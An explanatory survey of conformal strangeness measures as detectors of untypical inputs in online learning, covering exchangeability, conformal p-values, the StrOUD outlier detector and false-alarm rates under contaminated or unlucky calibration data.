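# Strangeness measures as detectors of untypical inputs in online learning systems

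## Learning from a stream and recognising an untypical input

A strangeness measure, also called a nonconformity measure, scores how poorly an example fits a collection of others, regardless of their order. A learning system can use this score as a warning. If a new input is stranger than nearly all earlier ones, the system has little basis for its prediction, and anyone who relies on that prediction has reason to be careful. The idea developed within conformal prediction, a family of methods that attach a known error rate to the output of almost any learning algorithm. It is well suited to online learning, where examples arrive one at a time and each can update the system before the next arrives.

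### The online protocol

An object is the input to be judged, a label is the answer to be predicted for it, and an example is an object with its label. For a machine that reads postcodes, the object is a small image and the label is a digit from 0 to 9. Much of the research on strangeness measures uses the USPS data set, which contains 9298 images of handwritten digits from the US mail, each 16 by 16 greyscale pixels.

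*Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning* (Gammerman and Vovk, 2008) describes online learning as a loop. Suppose the digit reader has seen 500 labelled examples when image 501 arrives without its label. The system predicts the label from the new image and the 500 earlier examples. It then receives the true label, say a 4, and records whether its prediction was right. It adds the image and its label to the earlier examples, so it has 501 examples to use when predicting the label of image 502. The system learns in the sense that its predictions should improve as it collects more examples.

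In the more familiar batch setting, the system trains once on a fixed set and is then given test objects with no further feedback. In online learning, the data used for one prediction overlap almost entirely with the data used for the next, which seems to make analysis harder. Shafer and Vovk (2008), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, explain why this overlap does not harm conformal methods. Under the right assumptions, the methods' errors at successive steps are independent, so a 5% chance of error at each step gives an error rate of about 5% over a long run.

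If image 502 shows the letter K, an ordinary classifier still outputs a digit, because it computes a score for each of the ten digits and picks the highest, with no option for "none of these". Converting the scores to percentages doesn't help much, because the percentages have to add up to 100 across the ten digits and so compare the digits with each other. A K that looks slightly more like a 4 than like any other digit can therefore be classified as a 4 with high confidence.

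Vovk, Gammerman and Saunders (1999), in *Machine-Learning Applications of Algorithmic Randomness*, complained that most learning algorithms give only "bare predictions", with no measure of confidence. Their example is a system trained on clear 2s and 7s that then receives a shape between the two. The K, by contrast, lies outside all the classes. Vovk (2002), in *Universal Well-Calibrated Algorithm for On-line Classification*, handles both cases by letting the system output a set of labels. A doubtful shape can get the set {2, 7}. An object that fits no label gets the empty set, which is always an error but signals that the object is untypical and looks very different from the earlier ones. Because the method fixes the total error rate, Vovk would like as many of the errors as possible to be empty sets.

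### Exchangeability

Calling an input untypical requires an assumption about typical inputs. The usual assumption is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the data is equally probable. For example, three images, a 2, a 5 and a 7, can arrive in six orders, and under exchangeability each order has probability one sixth. Each image comes last in two of the six orders, so its probability of coming last is one third.

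If the three images come from the same source, the chance that the strangest one arrived last is one in three. With 100 images, the chance is one in 100. So if the newest image is stranger than all 99 before it, either something with a probability of 1% has happened or the newest image did not come from the same source as the others.

Shafer and Vovk illustrate exchangeability with a bag of tiles. One person writes the data on the tiles, shakes them in the bag and hands it to a second person, who can see the values but not their original order. The data are exchangeable if the second person can do no better than to treat that order as a series of blind draws from the bag. With the tiles 3, 4, 4, 7 and 7, there are 30 distinguishable arrangements, each with probability 1/30.

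Most of machine learning makes the stronger assumption that the examples are independent draws from one distribution. Such draws are exchangeable because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its examples, and the order of the factors doesn't change the product. But exchangeable examples need not be independent. If we draw without replacement from a bag that holds only the numbers 2, 5 and 7, all six orders are equally likely, but the first two draws determine the third.

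For testing, the difference between assuming exchangeability and assuming independent draws from one distribution matters only when the data have a fixed length. *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences* (Vovk, 2025) considers seven observations that are the numbers 1 to 7, each appearing exactly once. An exchangeable source can produce that outcome every time, but independent draws from one distribution produce it with probability at most 7!/7⁷, about 0.6%. For endless streams, Bruno de Finetti's theorem of 1937 implies that if every initial stretch is exchangeable, the stream behaves as though someone had picked a distribution at random and then drawn every example from it independently. A test on such a stream therefore cannot reject one assumption without rejecting the other, so an online system loses nothing in testing by assuming only exchangeability.

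Anything that makes an example's position informative breaks the exchangeability assumption. The post office might install a new scanner, the stream might contain runs of digits by the same writer, or someone might have sorted the images beforehand. The USPS digits are a mild case. Shafer and Vovk ran a predictor with a nominal error rate of 5% through the collection in its original order. It erred on 5% of the first 7291 images, the usual training set, and on 8% of the last 2007, the usual test set. After a random shuffle, the rate was 5% in both parts. Shafer and Vovk add that any reasonable test would reject exchangeability for the original order, and that whether 8% in place of 5% is tolerable depends on the application. Shuffling requires the whole collection in advance, so it can't be used on a live stream.

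### Tests, false alarms and missed detections

A statistical test starts with a hypothesis, which for the digit reader is that the new image comes from the same source as the earlier ones and is exchangeable with them. The tester chooses in advance a set of outcomes that would be rare if the hypothesis were true, and rejects the hypothesis if one of them occurs. The threshold, commonly 1% or 5%, is the largest total probability those outcomes may have under the hypothesis. Here the outcome is a conformal p-value, the share of examples at least as strange as the new one, and the system flags the image if the p-value is at or below the threshold.

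Naming the outcome in advance matters. The chance of exactly 500 heads in 1000 tosses of a fair coin is only about 2.5%, so if someone named that outcome beforehand as a sign that the tosses were not independent, getting it is some evidence that they were not. It is no evidence if someone only noticed it afterwards, because every other count is even less likely.

A test can raise a false alarm by flagging an ordinary digit, or it can miss a foreign input, such as a letter O that passes for a zero. With a threshold of 1%, a run of 2000 ordinary digits should produce at most about 20 false alarms. Lowering the threshold reduces false alarms but causes the test to miss more letters.

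Exchangeability alone caps the false-alarm rate, whatever strangeness measure the system uses, but it does not guarantee any detection rate. The detection rate depends on which foreign inputs arrive and on whether the measure gives them high scores. A measure that assigned random scores would still keep the false-alarm rate under the cap, but it would flag letters no more often than digits. Shafer and Vovk similarly point out that any measure produces valid prediction sets, but only a good one makes them small enough to be useful.

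A flag at the 1% level also does not mean that the image is foreign with probability 99%. According to Gammerman and Vovk, a test value of 1% or less means that either the assumption about the source is false or a rare event has occurred. If one image in 10,000 is a letter and the test catches every letter, 10,000 images yield one true detection and about 100 false alarms.

### Slow and lazy teachers

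In the pure online protocol, the true label arrives immediately after every prediction. Gammerman and Vovk point out that this would be odd in practice. If a person in a mail-sorting centre supplied the right digit for every image, the centre could use those answers and would not need the machine.

Feedback can be weaker in two ways. A lazy teacher labels only some of the objects, such as every tenth. A slow teacher supplies labels after a delay, as when local post offices report misdirected mail some days later. A teacher can be both. For conformal predictors with random tie-breaking, the long-run error rate still settles at the promised level exactly when the ratio of each step number at which a label arrives to the previous one tends to 1. Labels at steps 10, 20, 30 and so on satisfy this condition, and the ratio between steps 1010 and 1000 is already 1.01. Labels at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and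 so on do not, because the ratio stays at 2. Feedback can therefore become sparser over time, provided that the gaps shrink relative to the time that has passed. The guarantee is weaker than in the pure protocol, where errors at different steps are independent.

An early warning is useful because labels arrive late. Once the label is in, the system can check its prediction and hardly needs a hint that it might be wrong. Before that, it has only the object and the earlier examples, and it can compute strangeness from those by trying each possible label on the object in turn. If it flags the K at that point, the envelope can go to a human sorter before it leaves for the wrong town. A K may never get a correct label, since none of the ten digits is right.

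### Where the idea came from

Whether one can tell from a single sequence that it is random is a question older than machine learning. Ordinary probability theory gives little help, since a fair coin produces ten heads in a row as often as any other particular sequence of ten. In the 1960s the mathematicians Andrei Kolmogorov and Per Martin-Löf used computation to study which finite strings of zeros and ones could plausibly result from independent trials, though, as Vovk notes in the 2025 paper, their formal definition tested exchangeability. A randomness test, in Martin-Löf's sense, assigns each data sequence a number between 0 and 1 so that, for any threshold, the probability of a value at or below it is no greater than the threshold itself if the hypothesis is true. A computer must also be able to approximate the value from above. Vovk, Gammerman and Saunders describe such a test as "a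 device for finding unusual features" in data. Martin-Löf proved that one of these tests is the smallest, up to a constant factor. This universal test detects every kind of regularity that any other test detects. Prediction with it would be simple in principle, because one could try each of the ten digits as the label of a new image and check which completed sequence still looks random. If none does, either the earlier data were not random or the new image does not belong with them, as in Vovk and colleagues' example of letters arriving after a training set of digits.

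Nobody can carry out the universal test, because it is not computable. A program can keep finding new patterns and lowering its estimate forever, without anyone knowing whether the current value is final. Vovk and colleagues listed this among the reasons why algorithmic randomness had stayed a topic in pure mathematics, along with the scarcity of work on computable approximations and the theory's focus on binary strings. A year earlier, in 1998, Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik had presented a practical approach in *Learning by Transduction* (2013). They used a support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary between two classes depends on a usually small number of difficult examples called support vectors. They gave a new image the label 2, then the label 7, and checked each time whether it became a support vector. If it did under both labels, and support vectors were few, the data were improbable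 whichever label was right, and in their experiments predictions in such cases were typically very poor. The evidence was thin, with 100 test images and a single pair of digits, but it linked untypical inputs to unreliable predictions. Later work kept this logic but allowed other scores. Any computable rule that ignores the order of the examples can serve as a strangeness measure, and ranking the new example's score among the earlier ones gives a valid randomness test that a computer can finish. *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer, 2005) collected the theory, and its second edition adds a chapter on protecting learning algorithms against changes in the data. These computable tests detect less than the universal test, which would respond to every regularity, because a strangeness measure responds only to the kind of oddity its designer chose to score.

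## How a strangeness measure scores an example

Exchangeability limits the false-alarm rate under any strangeness measure, but how many foreign inputs a system detects depends on the measure. Most common measures can be computed in a line or two of arithmetic. At least one popular measure can rate an extremely distant object as ordinary.

### The definition

Shafer and Vovk write a strangeness measure as a function A(B, z). It takes a bag B of examples and one further example z, and returns a number that should be high if z fits badly with the bag. The bag has no order but can hold the same example more than once. To score a whole data set, the system compares each example with the rest, so the score of zᵢ is αᵢ = A(all examples except zᵢ, zᵢ).

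Gammerman and Vovk require a strangeness measure to turn a list of n examples into a list of n scores. If two examples change places, their scores must change places too, and every other score must stay the same. For example, if three images of digits score 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, swapping the first two images must change the list of scores to 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4.

This rule is easy to break by accident. Scoring each image by its difference from the previous one breaks it, and so does training a model on 500 old images and then using it to score both those 500 and image 501. The model has already adapted to the old images, so they tend to look less strange than the new one merely because they came first. Training on all 501 images or on separate data avoids the problem. Shafer and Vovk mention that some support vector machine programs break the rule more subtly, because their results depend on the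 order of the examples. Shuffling the examples beforehand fixes this.

If the examples are exchangeable, the swapping rule makes their scores exchangeable too, so the newest example is no more likely than any other to have the highest score.

Once the examples have scores, only their ranking matters, because a p-value counts the scores that are at least as high. Squaring a set of distances doesn't change the ranking, nor does using the sum of five distances instead of their average. It also makes no difference whether an example counts towards the average from which the system measures its distance, because including it multiplies every distance by the same factor, n/(n + 1) for a bag of n examples. According to Zeni, Fontana and Vantini (2020), in *Conformal Prediction*, the prediction method underneath the score matters far more. They add that whether a given function is an appropriate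 measure will always be open to discussion, since it depends on the context.

### Averages, neighbours, densities and support vectors

The simplest score is an example's distance from an average. Shafer and Vovk apply it to counts that students of Emanuel Czuber produced in 1900 by drawing balls from an urn. The first 19 counts range from 10 to 22, with an average of about 16.5. If the twentieth were 24, the average of all twenty would be 16.9. The 24 would be 7.1 away from that average and the 10 would be 6.9 away, so the 24 would be the strangest of the twenty. A count of 23 would not be the strangest, because the 10 would be farther from the average.

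With labelled data, the usual version is the distance from an example to the average of its own class. This distance should account for some features varying more than others. The Mahalanobis distance does so by measuring how far an example lies from the class average relative to the spread of the class in each direction. Its standard formula inverts the covariance matrix, which is impossible when there are too few examples for the number of features. *MMDCP* (2025) therefore uses only the variance of each feature and ignores correlations between features.

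An average represents a class poorly when the class has several varieties. Some people cross their 7s and some don't, so the average 7 has a faint grey bar that few real 7s have. An image with the same faint bar would look more typical than a real 7 of either kind. One remedy is to split the data into clusters and measure the distance to the nearest cluster centre. *No Free Lunch But A Cheaper Supper* (Calikus, Nowaczyk and colleagues, 2019) includes this among four strangeness measures for data streams.

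Neighbour scores do without a centre. One of them adds up the distances from an object to its K nearest neighbours, either within its class or among all the earlier objects. Another is the nearest-neighbour ratio:

α = (sum of distances to the K nearest objects with the same label) / (sum of distances to the K nearest objects with a different label)

An image labelled 4 that lies close to other 4s gets a low ratio. If the same image is labelled 9, the distances to the nearby 4s go in the denominator instead, and the ratio rises sharply.

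A density estimate measures how crowded the earlier data are around an object, and low density means high strangeness. A kernel density estimator puts a small bump on each earlier object and adds up the bumps. Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman (2018), in *Cautious Deep Learning*, fit one density to each class and mention that distance to the nearest neighbours is a faster substitute. Density is hard to estimate when objects have many features, but they suggest that a rough estimate may be enough, since it only has to put objects in roughly the right order. *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems* (2019) avoids density estimation by training a classifier to tell each class from the unlabelled new data.

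A measure based on density alone gives high strangeness scores to objects in a sparse but normal region. The local outlier factor, another measure in Calikus and colleagues' framework, compares the density around an object with the density around its neighbours. An object two units from a tight group can therefore score as stranger than one three units from a loose group.

A support vector machine scores each example by its Lagrange multiplier, a weight assigned during training. The weight is zero for examples well within their own side of the boundary and positive for the support vectors. A large weight marks an example that is hard to fit.

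These scores can disagree a lot about one object. Shafer and Vovk took a random sample of 25 irises from two species, *setosa* and *versicolor*, and tried to identify the last flower from its sepal length of 6.8 cm, the longest in the sample. Under its true label, *versicolor*, its distance to the species average was 0.7 cm, and only 2 of the 25 flowers, itself included, scored at least as high. By the nearest-neighbour ratio, 8 of the 25 did. By a simplified support vector score, all 25 did, because the flower was on the correct side of the boundary and so scored zero. The ratio set the flower apart for an odd reason, which is that no other flower had exactly the same sepal length. About two thirds of the flowers did have such a match, which gave them a score of zero.

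Shafer and Vovk then drew 1000 such samples and made a prediction set for each at a threshold of 8%. The sets were empty 49 times with the species average, 9 times with the ratio and once with the support vector score. These visible errors made up 60% of all errors for the species average, compared with 22% for the ratio and 2% for the support vector score.

### Strange objects and strange pairings

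An example can be strange because its label doesn't fit the object, as when a clear image of a 4 is labelled 9, or because the object itself is strange, as with an image of the letter K, which no digit fits. Choosing the right digit requires scores that rise when the label doesn't fit, while recognising the K requires scores that rise when the object is strange.

A small example shows the difference between the two. Suppose class A lies at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line and class B at 10, 11, 12 and 13. One new object lies at 1.5, in the middle of class A, but is labeled B. Another lies at 100 and is also labeled B, the closer class. The table compares their scores with the highest score of any old example.

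| Score (one neighbour where relevant) | Highest old score | Object at 1.5, label B | Object at 100, label B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to own-class average | 2 | 10 | 88.5 |
| Distance to overall average | 7.4 | 5 | 93.5 |
| Distance to nearest object of the same class | 1 | 8.5 | 87 |
| Distance to nearest object of any class | 1 | 0.5 | 87 |
| Nearest-neighbour ratio | 0.14 | 17 | 0.90 |
| Simplified support vector score | 0 | ∞ | 0 |

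Scores that ignore the labels cannot detect the bad pairing of object and label. The support vector score misses the distant object, and would stay the same even if the object lay at 100,000. Distances within a class and densities for each class respond to both. An object that is only mislabelled scores as typical once the system tries the correct label, while a strange object scores as strange under every label.

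A classifier's own probabilities, which many modern systems turn into strangeness scores, mainly describe the pairing. *Exact Optimization of Conformal Predictors via Incremental and Decremental Learning* (2021) gives the general form: the score is minus the classifier's confidence in the label. Hechtlinger and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain what goes wrong with this. The probability of label y given object x is

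p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

and dividing by p(x) removes the information about how rare the object is. Suppose two classes are equally common, and the density of some bizarre object is 10⁻⁹ under the first and 10⁻¹² under the second. Neither class produces such objects in practice, yet the first label gets a probability of 99.9%. The objects for which no label gets a good score are the ones where all the labels are about equally probable. Hechtlinger and colleagues object that a system should answer those with every label, and keep the empty set for objects unlike anything it has seen.

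In an example using two measurements of three iris species, a support vector machine assigned almost the whole plane to one species, including regions with no flowers. A nearest-neighbour classifier gave equally definite predictions, but with quite different borders between species. Prediction sets based on p(x|y) were empty away from the data. However, estimating a separate density for each class leaves out how the classes relate to one another, information that helps distinguish similar classes.

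### How the nearest-neighbour ratio can miss a distant object

The ratio of 0.90 in the table stands out only because the two classes are far apart, which keeps the old examples' ratios small. If the classes interleaved instead, with class A at 0, 2, 4 and 6 and class B at 1, 3, 5 and 7, every old example would be at distance 2 from the nearest example of its own class and at distance 1 from the nearest example of the other class, so every old ratio would be 2.

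A new object arrives at 100. Its nearest A is at 6, a distance of 94, and its nearest B is at 7, a distance of 93. Its ratio is 94/93, about 1.01, with the label A and 93/94, about 0.99, with the label B. Both are below 2, so the object looks the least strange of all nine examples. Moving it farther out does not help detect it, because the two distances become proportionally closer and the ratio approaches 1.

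The numerator alone correctly marks the new object as strange, because its distance to the nearest classmate is 94 or 93, compared with 2 for every old object. The denominator helps in choosing between labels, but here it cancels the large distance that a warning should detect. How much this matters depends on the old data. If the classes are well separated, most old ratios are far below 1 and a distant object still stands out. It does not stand out if many old examples lie near members of another class.

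### StrOUD: dropping the denominator

Barbará, Domeniconi and Rogers (2006) encountered this failure with real data in *Detecting Outliers using Transduction and Statistical Testing*. They first used the ratio from an early conformal classifier, but outliers could score much like ordinary points because both sums in the ratio were large. They therefore kept only the numerator, the sum of the distances to the K nearest points. Other researchers had already used that sum to rank points and report the top n as outliers, but that method reports n outliers regardless of how many the data contain. Barbará and colleagues added a statistical test and named the resulting method StrOUD, for strangeness-based outlier detection.

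StrOUD uses clusters of normal data in place of classes. For each old point, it computes the sum of distances to the K nearest points in the same cluster. When a new point arrives, StrOUD computes the same sum for each cluster and uses it to find the point's p-value in that cluster. If the largest of these p-values is at or below a threshold τ, the new point fits none of the clusters and StrOUD flags it.

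As a shortcut, StrOUD also leaves the old points' scores unchanged, although the new point could be a near neighbour of some of them and lower their scores. The old scores can then be slightly too high, which makes the new point less likely to be flagged. This happens only if the new point is close to old ones and so hardly an outlier. The argument holds when the system judges points one at a time. If it adds a point to a cluster, as an online learner would, it may have to recompute the scores of the others.

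The main test used the logs of an online bookstore. Each record counted how often a visitor had used each of 12 functions, such as searching or paying. Barbará and colleagues formed three clusters from 101,808 ordinary sessions and tested StrOUD on 65,536 further records, including 360 outliers, which were robot sessions. With K = 1, it detected 97.78% of the robot sessions and flagged 0.26% of the ordinary ones. The figures were 99.44% and 0.45% with K = 5, 99.72% and 0.50% with K = 10, and 100% and 0.53% with K = 20. Because ordinary sessions were so common, even 0.53% meant about 345 false alarms, nearly as many as the robot sessions. When StrOUD treated all the old data as one group, it detected 99.72% of the robot sessions but flagged 4.97% of the ordinary ones, or about 3200.

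Part of that difference comes from the threshold. For an overall confidence of 95% with three clusters, Barbará and colleagues set τ to 0.017, reasoning that three tests give three chances of error. But an ordinary point raises a false alarm only if all three tests reject it, including the one for its own cluster, so the false-alarm rate should stay at or below roughly 1.7%. The version with clusters was therefore stricter than the version without them, which used τ = 0.05.

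The bookstore test was also fairly easy. Barbará and colleagues defined a robot as a session with 50 or more clicks. A session's 12 counts add up to its total clicks, so robots are far from ordinary sessions almost by definition, and a distance score is likely to detect them.

The texture test did not have this built-in advantage. The data described 11 materials, such as grass, calf leather and handmade paper, with 40 numbers per pixel. Barbará and colleagues left one material out of the normal data and used its 500 records as outliers. With 4250 normal records in ten clusters and K = 5, StrOUD detected 98.4% of the outliers and raised no false alarms on 223 ordinary test records. Without clusters, it detected all 500 outliers but falsely flagged 11 of the 223 ordinary records (4.93%).

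### Outliers hidden in the normal data

The normal data in the tests so far were clean, which is unlikely in a real stream. Barbará and colleagues therefore hid between 10 and 100 records of the left-out material among the normal texture data and ran two tests. In one, StrOUD looked for the hidden outliers by comparing each record with all the others. In the other, it used the contaminated data, without cleaning them, to judge new records. Each cell of the table gives the detection rate followed by the false-alarm rate.

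| Hidden outliers | K | Finding the hidden outliers | Judging new records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (0.23%) | 5 | 100% / 2.23% | 100% / 4.93% |
| 10 (0.23%) | 10 | 100% / 3.48% | 100% / 4.93% |
| 20 (0.46%) | 5 | 90% / 2.16% | 99.58% / 4.93% |
| 20 (0.46%) | 10 | 100% / 3.27% | 100% / 4.93% |
| 50 (1.16%) | 10 | 74% / 2.63% | 88.22% / 4.03% |
| 50 (1.16%) | 20 | 94% / 3.27% | 94.44% / 4.93% |
| 50 (1.16%) | 40 | 100% / 3.62% | not reported |
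| 50 (1.16%) | 100 | not reported | 99.77% / 3.14% |
| 100 (2.29%) | 40 | 60% / 3.27% | 64.75% / 4.04% |
| 100 (2.29%) | 100 | 95% / 3.62% | 94.75% / 3.14% |

Detection fails when K is small compared with the number of hidden outliers, because a new outlier of the same material then has enough close neighbours among them to get a low score. With a larger K, the sum includes more distant points, and the outlier's score rises again. Nobody knows in advance how many outliers the data contain, so Barbará and colleagues fall back on a rule of thumb. They note that K = 100, about 2.3% of the data, was enough here.

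Hidden outliers with high scores also fill the top of the ranking, which makes a new outlier harder to flag, and a larger K does not prevent this. With 100 hidden outliers among 4350 records, a new outlier can still be flagged at a 5% threshold even if all 100 score higher. At 1%, it would have to be stranger than all but about 42 of the old records, and therefore stranger than more than half of the hidden outliers.

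Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, later worked out the theory. With n₀ ordinary and n₁ hidden foreign examples and a threshold α, the false-alarm rate is at most

α − (n₁ / (n₀ + 1)) × (1 − α − F)

where F is the expected share of the hidden outliers that score at or below the cut-off for a flag. If most hidden outliers score high, F is small and the false-alarm rate drops below α. The detection rate usually drops as well. Putting in 4250 ordinary records, 100 hidden outliers, α = 5% and F = 0 gives 2.8%. StrOUD's measured rate with K = 100 was 3.14%, or 7 of 223 records. The match is only suggestive, because the theorem assumes a score trained on separate data and StrOUD has no such split.

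Deleting every record that looks suspicious is unsafe because it can also remove unusual but legitimate ones. In the cleaning test with 100 hidden outliers and K = 100, StrOUD picked out 95 of the outliers along with roughly 150 ordinary records. Without those ordinary records, the remaining data look more uniform than the source is, and later ordinary inputs get flagged too often. Bashari and colleagues saw this kind of increase in false alarms when they trimmed the highest scores. They propose that a person check a limited number of the top-scoring examples, perhaps 50, and remove only the confirmed outliers.

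### What the distance and the features assume

Barbará and colleagues used straight-line distance throughout and acknowledge that strangeness depends on this choice. On the bookstore counts, this distance makes ten extra searches as strange as ten extra payments. On digit images, comparing pixel by pixel can put a 4 far from an identical 4 shifted two pixels to the left, perhaps farther than from a well-placed K.

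Some objects are not lists of numbers of equal length, so measuring the distance between them requires a special definition. For ship tracks, Smith (2016), in *The efficiency of conformal predictors for anomaly detection*, describes earlier work that used the Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from any point on either track to the other track. Curves can be compared with each other or with a mean curve. *Conformal Anomaly Detection for Functional Data with Elastic Distance Metrics* (2025) used a mean curve and found fewer outliers in one batch than an earlier analysis that compared the curves with each other. The new analysis also used more data, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

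The choice of features matters at least as much as the formula. Gammerman and Vovk allow the system to convert objects into features first and measure ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖, where F is the conversion. Barbará and colleagues used such a conversion to compare StrOUD with a rival program that could handle only four dimensions, reducing their data to the four directions of greatest variation. With K = 5, the detection rate fell only from 99.44% to 98.99% on the bookstore data, but from 98.4% to 87.2% on the texture data. The reduction had discarded directions in which the data vary little, which can still be the ones that distinguish a foreign material.

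Calikus and colleagues treat the features, the choice of reference data and the strangeness measure as separate parts that a designer can combine. They built 20 detectors this way and tested them on two collections of time series, and no combination was best in every case. A designer who expects a particular kind of foreign input can at least check that the features distinguish it from the normal data. For example, if F gives a K and a 4 the same features, any distance computed from those features will be the same for both.

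## From a score to a flag with a known false-alarm rate

A strangeness score has no fixed scale. A distance of 340 may be ordinary in one collection of digit images and extreme in another, so you can't tell from a cut-off on the score how often the system will flag ordinary inputs. Conformal methods instead use the rank of the new score among the earlier ones, because exchangeability determines the distribution of that rank.

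### The conformal p-value

Suppose n reference examples have the scores α₁ to αₙ and the new example has the score αₙ₊₁. Gammerman and Vovk define the p-value of the new example as

p = (number of scores αᵢ, for i from 1 to n + 1, with αᵢ ≥ αₙ₊₁) / (n + 1)

The p-value counts the new example itself, so if 3 of 99 reference images score at least as high as a new image, its p-value is (3 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 4%. The system flags the image at a 5% threshold but not at 1%. An example can be an object alone, if the measure ignores labels, or an object paired with a candidate label.

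A counting argument shows that this caps the false-alarm rate. With 100 exchangeable examples and a threshold of 5%, an example meets the threshold if at most five of the 100 scores, including its own, are at least as high as its own. At most five examples can meet this condition, because if six did, the lowest-scoring of them would have six scores at least as high as its own. Each example is equally likely to be the newest, so the probability that the newest meets the condition is at most 5/100. For a general threshold ε, the same argument gives a probability of at most k/(n + 1), where k is ε(n + 1) rounded down, and this is never more than ε.

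The new example is included in the count, so the p-value cannot be smaller than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of reference examples. With 99 reference examples, the minimum is 1%. With 98, it is 1/99, slightly above 1%, so a system with a 1% threshold would never flag anything, however strange.

Rounding can also make flags rarer than the threshold suggests. Vejling, Pandey and colleagues (2025) show in *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* that, without ties, the false-alarm rate lies between k/(n + 1) and ε. With 150 reference examples and a 1% threshold, k is 1 and the rate is 1/151, about 0.66%. With 199 examples, k is 2 and the rate is exactly 1%.

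### Random tie-breaking and independence

Some measures produce many ties. A support vector machine gives most examples a score of zero. If 80 of 100 examples score zero and the new one is among them, its p-value is 100%, and no p-value between 20% and 100% can occur. The false-alarm rate stays under the threshold but can be well below it. Gammerman and Vovk break ties at random with a "smoothed" p-value:

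p = (number of scores above αₙ₊₁ + η × number of scores equal to αₙ₊₁) / (n + 1)

Here η is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. In the example, p becomes (20 + 80η)/100, which ranges from 20% to 100%.

If the examples are independent draws from one distribution, smoothed p-values are uniform, so every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. In the online protocol, they are also independent of each other. Gammerman and Vovk state this result in terms of errors, where an error means that the true example's p-value falls below a chosen threshold. This happens with probability equal to the threshold, independently at each step.

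The p-values are independent even though successive steps share most of their data, as an example with three images shows. Suppose the images have different scores and are equally likely to arrive in any of the six possible orders. The second image has two possible ranks among the first two, and the third has three possible ranks among all three, which makes six combinations. Each order produces a different combination, so all six combinations are equally probable, and the second image's rank does not help predict the third's. Rescoring all the images at every step does not change this, because whichever image comes last, the earlier ones are still equally likely to have arrived in any order.

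The number of false flags in a long run is predictable. At a 1% threshold, 2000 ordinary digits should produce about 20 false flags, with a standard deviation of about 4.4, so most runs should have between 11 and 29. When Gammerman and Vovk ran a nearest-neighbour predictor through the shuffled USPS digits at a threshold of 2.5%, the true label fell below the threshold about 250 times in more than 9000 images.

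Random tie-breaking can cause meaningless flags at the start of a stream. The first image has no earlier examples to be compared with, so its smoothed p-value is η, and a 1% threshold flags it with probability 1% whatever it looks like. A sensible system would ignore flags until it has about 99 reference examples.

### Rescoring everything or setting calibration data aside

The full version of the method adds the new example to the others before scoring, so every score can change at every step. This takes a lot of computation. With a support vector machine, Gammerman and Vovk's predictor must solve a new training problem for every test object and every candidate label. For the 2,007 test images and ten digits of the USPS data, that means at least 20,070 training problems.

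The "inductive" or "split" version takes less computation because it trains a model only once, on part of the data, and sets the rest aside as calibration data. The system uses this fixed model to score the calibration examples and each new input, then ranks the new score among the calibration scores. Splitting the data leaves fewer examples for training and fewer for the ranking. With all 7291 USPS training images as reference data, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.014%. If the system sets aside only 999 of them for calibration, the smallest possible p-value rises to 0.1%.

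A fixed calibration set also makes the p-values dependent on one another. If the set happens to contain few oddly written digits, all later images look stranger than they should, and their p-values fall together. Bates, Candès and colleagues proved in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2022) that the correlation between the p-values of any two ordinary inputs is exactly 1/(n + 2) when there are no ties. With 1000 calibration examples, the correlation is about 0.001, which hardly matters for two inputs.

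P-values computed from the same calibration set are not independent, which matters a great deal when a test combines many of them. Fisher's method, a standard way to test whether a batch contains any foreign inputs, adds up −2 log p over the batch and compares the sum with what independent p-values would give. Bates and colleagues calculated that, for large samples, if the batch is three times the size of the calibration set, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of 20.5%. For the unluckiest tenth of calibration sets, the rate is at least 71.7%. They also derived a corrected version of the test.

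An online system can avoid the dependence without retraining its model by adding each new example to the calibration data after judging it. Gammerman and Vovk note that this online version of the split method regains the stronger kind of validity.

### The false-alarm rate of one calibration set

The cap on false alarms applies to the average rate over all the calibration sets the system might have had. Bates and colleagues describe a company that buys one expensive data set and relies on it from then on. The company wants to know the false-alarm rate for its own set, which may be higher than the average.

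The false-alarm rate for a single calibration set follows a known distribution if the examples are independent draws and the scores have no ties. With 99 calibration examples and a 5% threshold, the system flags an input if at most four calibration scores are at least as high as its own, which means that its score is above the fifth-highest calibration score. The false-alarm rate is therefore the share of the source that scores above that. For a randomly drawn example, the share of the source that scores higher is a uniform random number between 0 and 1. The false-alarm rate is thus the fifth-smallest of 99 independent uniform random numbers, which follows a Beta distribution with parameters 5 and 95.

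In general the distribution is Beta(k, n + 1 − k), where k is again ε(n + 1) rounded down. Its mean is q = k/(n + 1), and its standard deviation is the square root of q(1 − q)/(n + 2). The table gives the standard deviation in percentage points.

| Calibration examples | 5% threshold | 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 999 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 9999 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With 99 calibration examples and a 1% threshold, the spread in the true false-alarm rate is as large as the rate itself. The chance that it exceeds 2% is 0.98⁹⁹, or about 13.5%. At low thresholds, the relative spread can be wide even with a large calibration set, because it depends on the number of calibration examples beyond the cut-off. Bates and colleagues point out that with 1600 examples, a 10% threshold is very unlikely to produce a rate above 12%, but a 1% threshold may well produce one above 1.5%.

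The error does not average out with use. If a company's calibration set gives a false-alarm rate of 2%, the system will flag 2% of ordinary inputs until the company replaces the set. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) uses the tail of this Beta distribution as the probability of drawing a bad calibration set. It measures the effect of non-independent data by how far the actual distribution departs from the Beta.

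### Correcting for an unlucky calibration set

Bates and colleagues offer a correction that protects most users of a single calibration set. They choose bounds b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ for n uniform random numbers sorted from smallest to largest, so that with probability at least 1 − δ, the i-th smallest number is at most bᵢ for every i at once. The i-th smallest number is the true false-alarm rate of a system that flags p-values up to i/(n + 1), so bᵢ is an upper bound on that rate. The system then replaces each p-value of i/(n + 1) with bᵢ.

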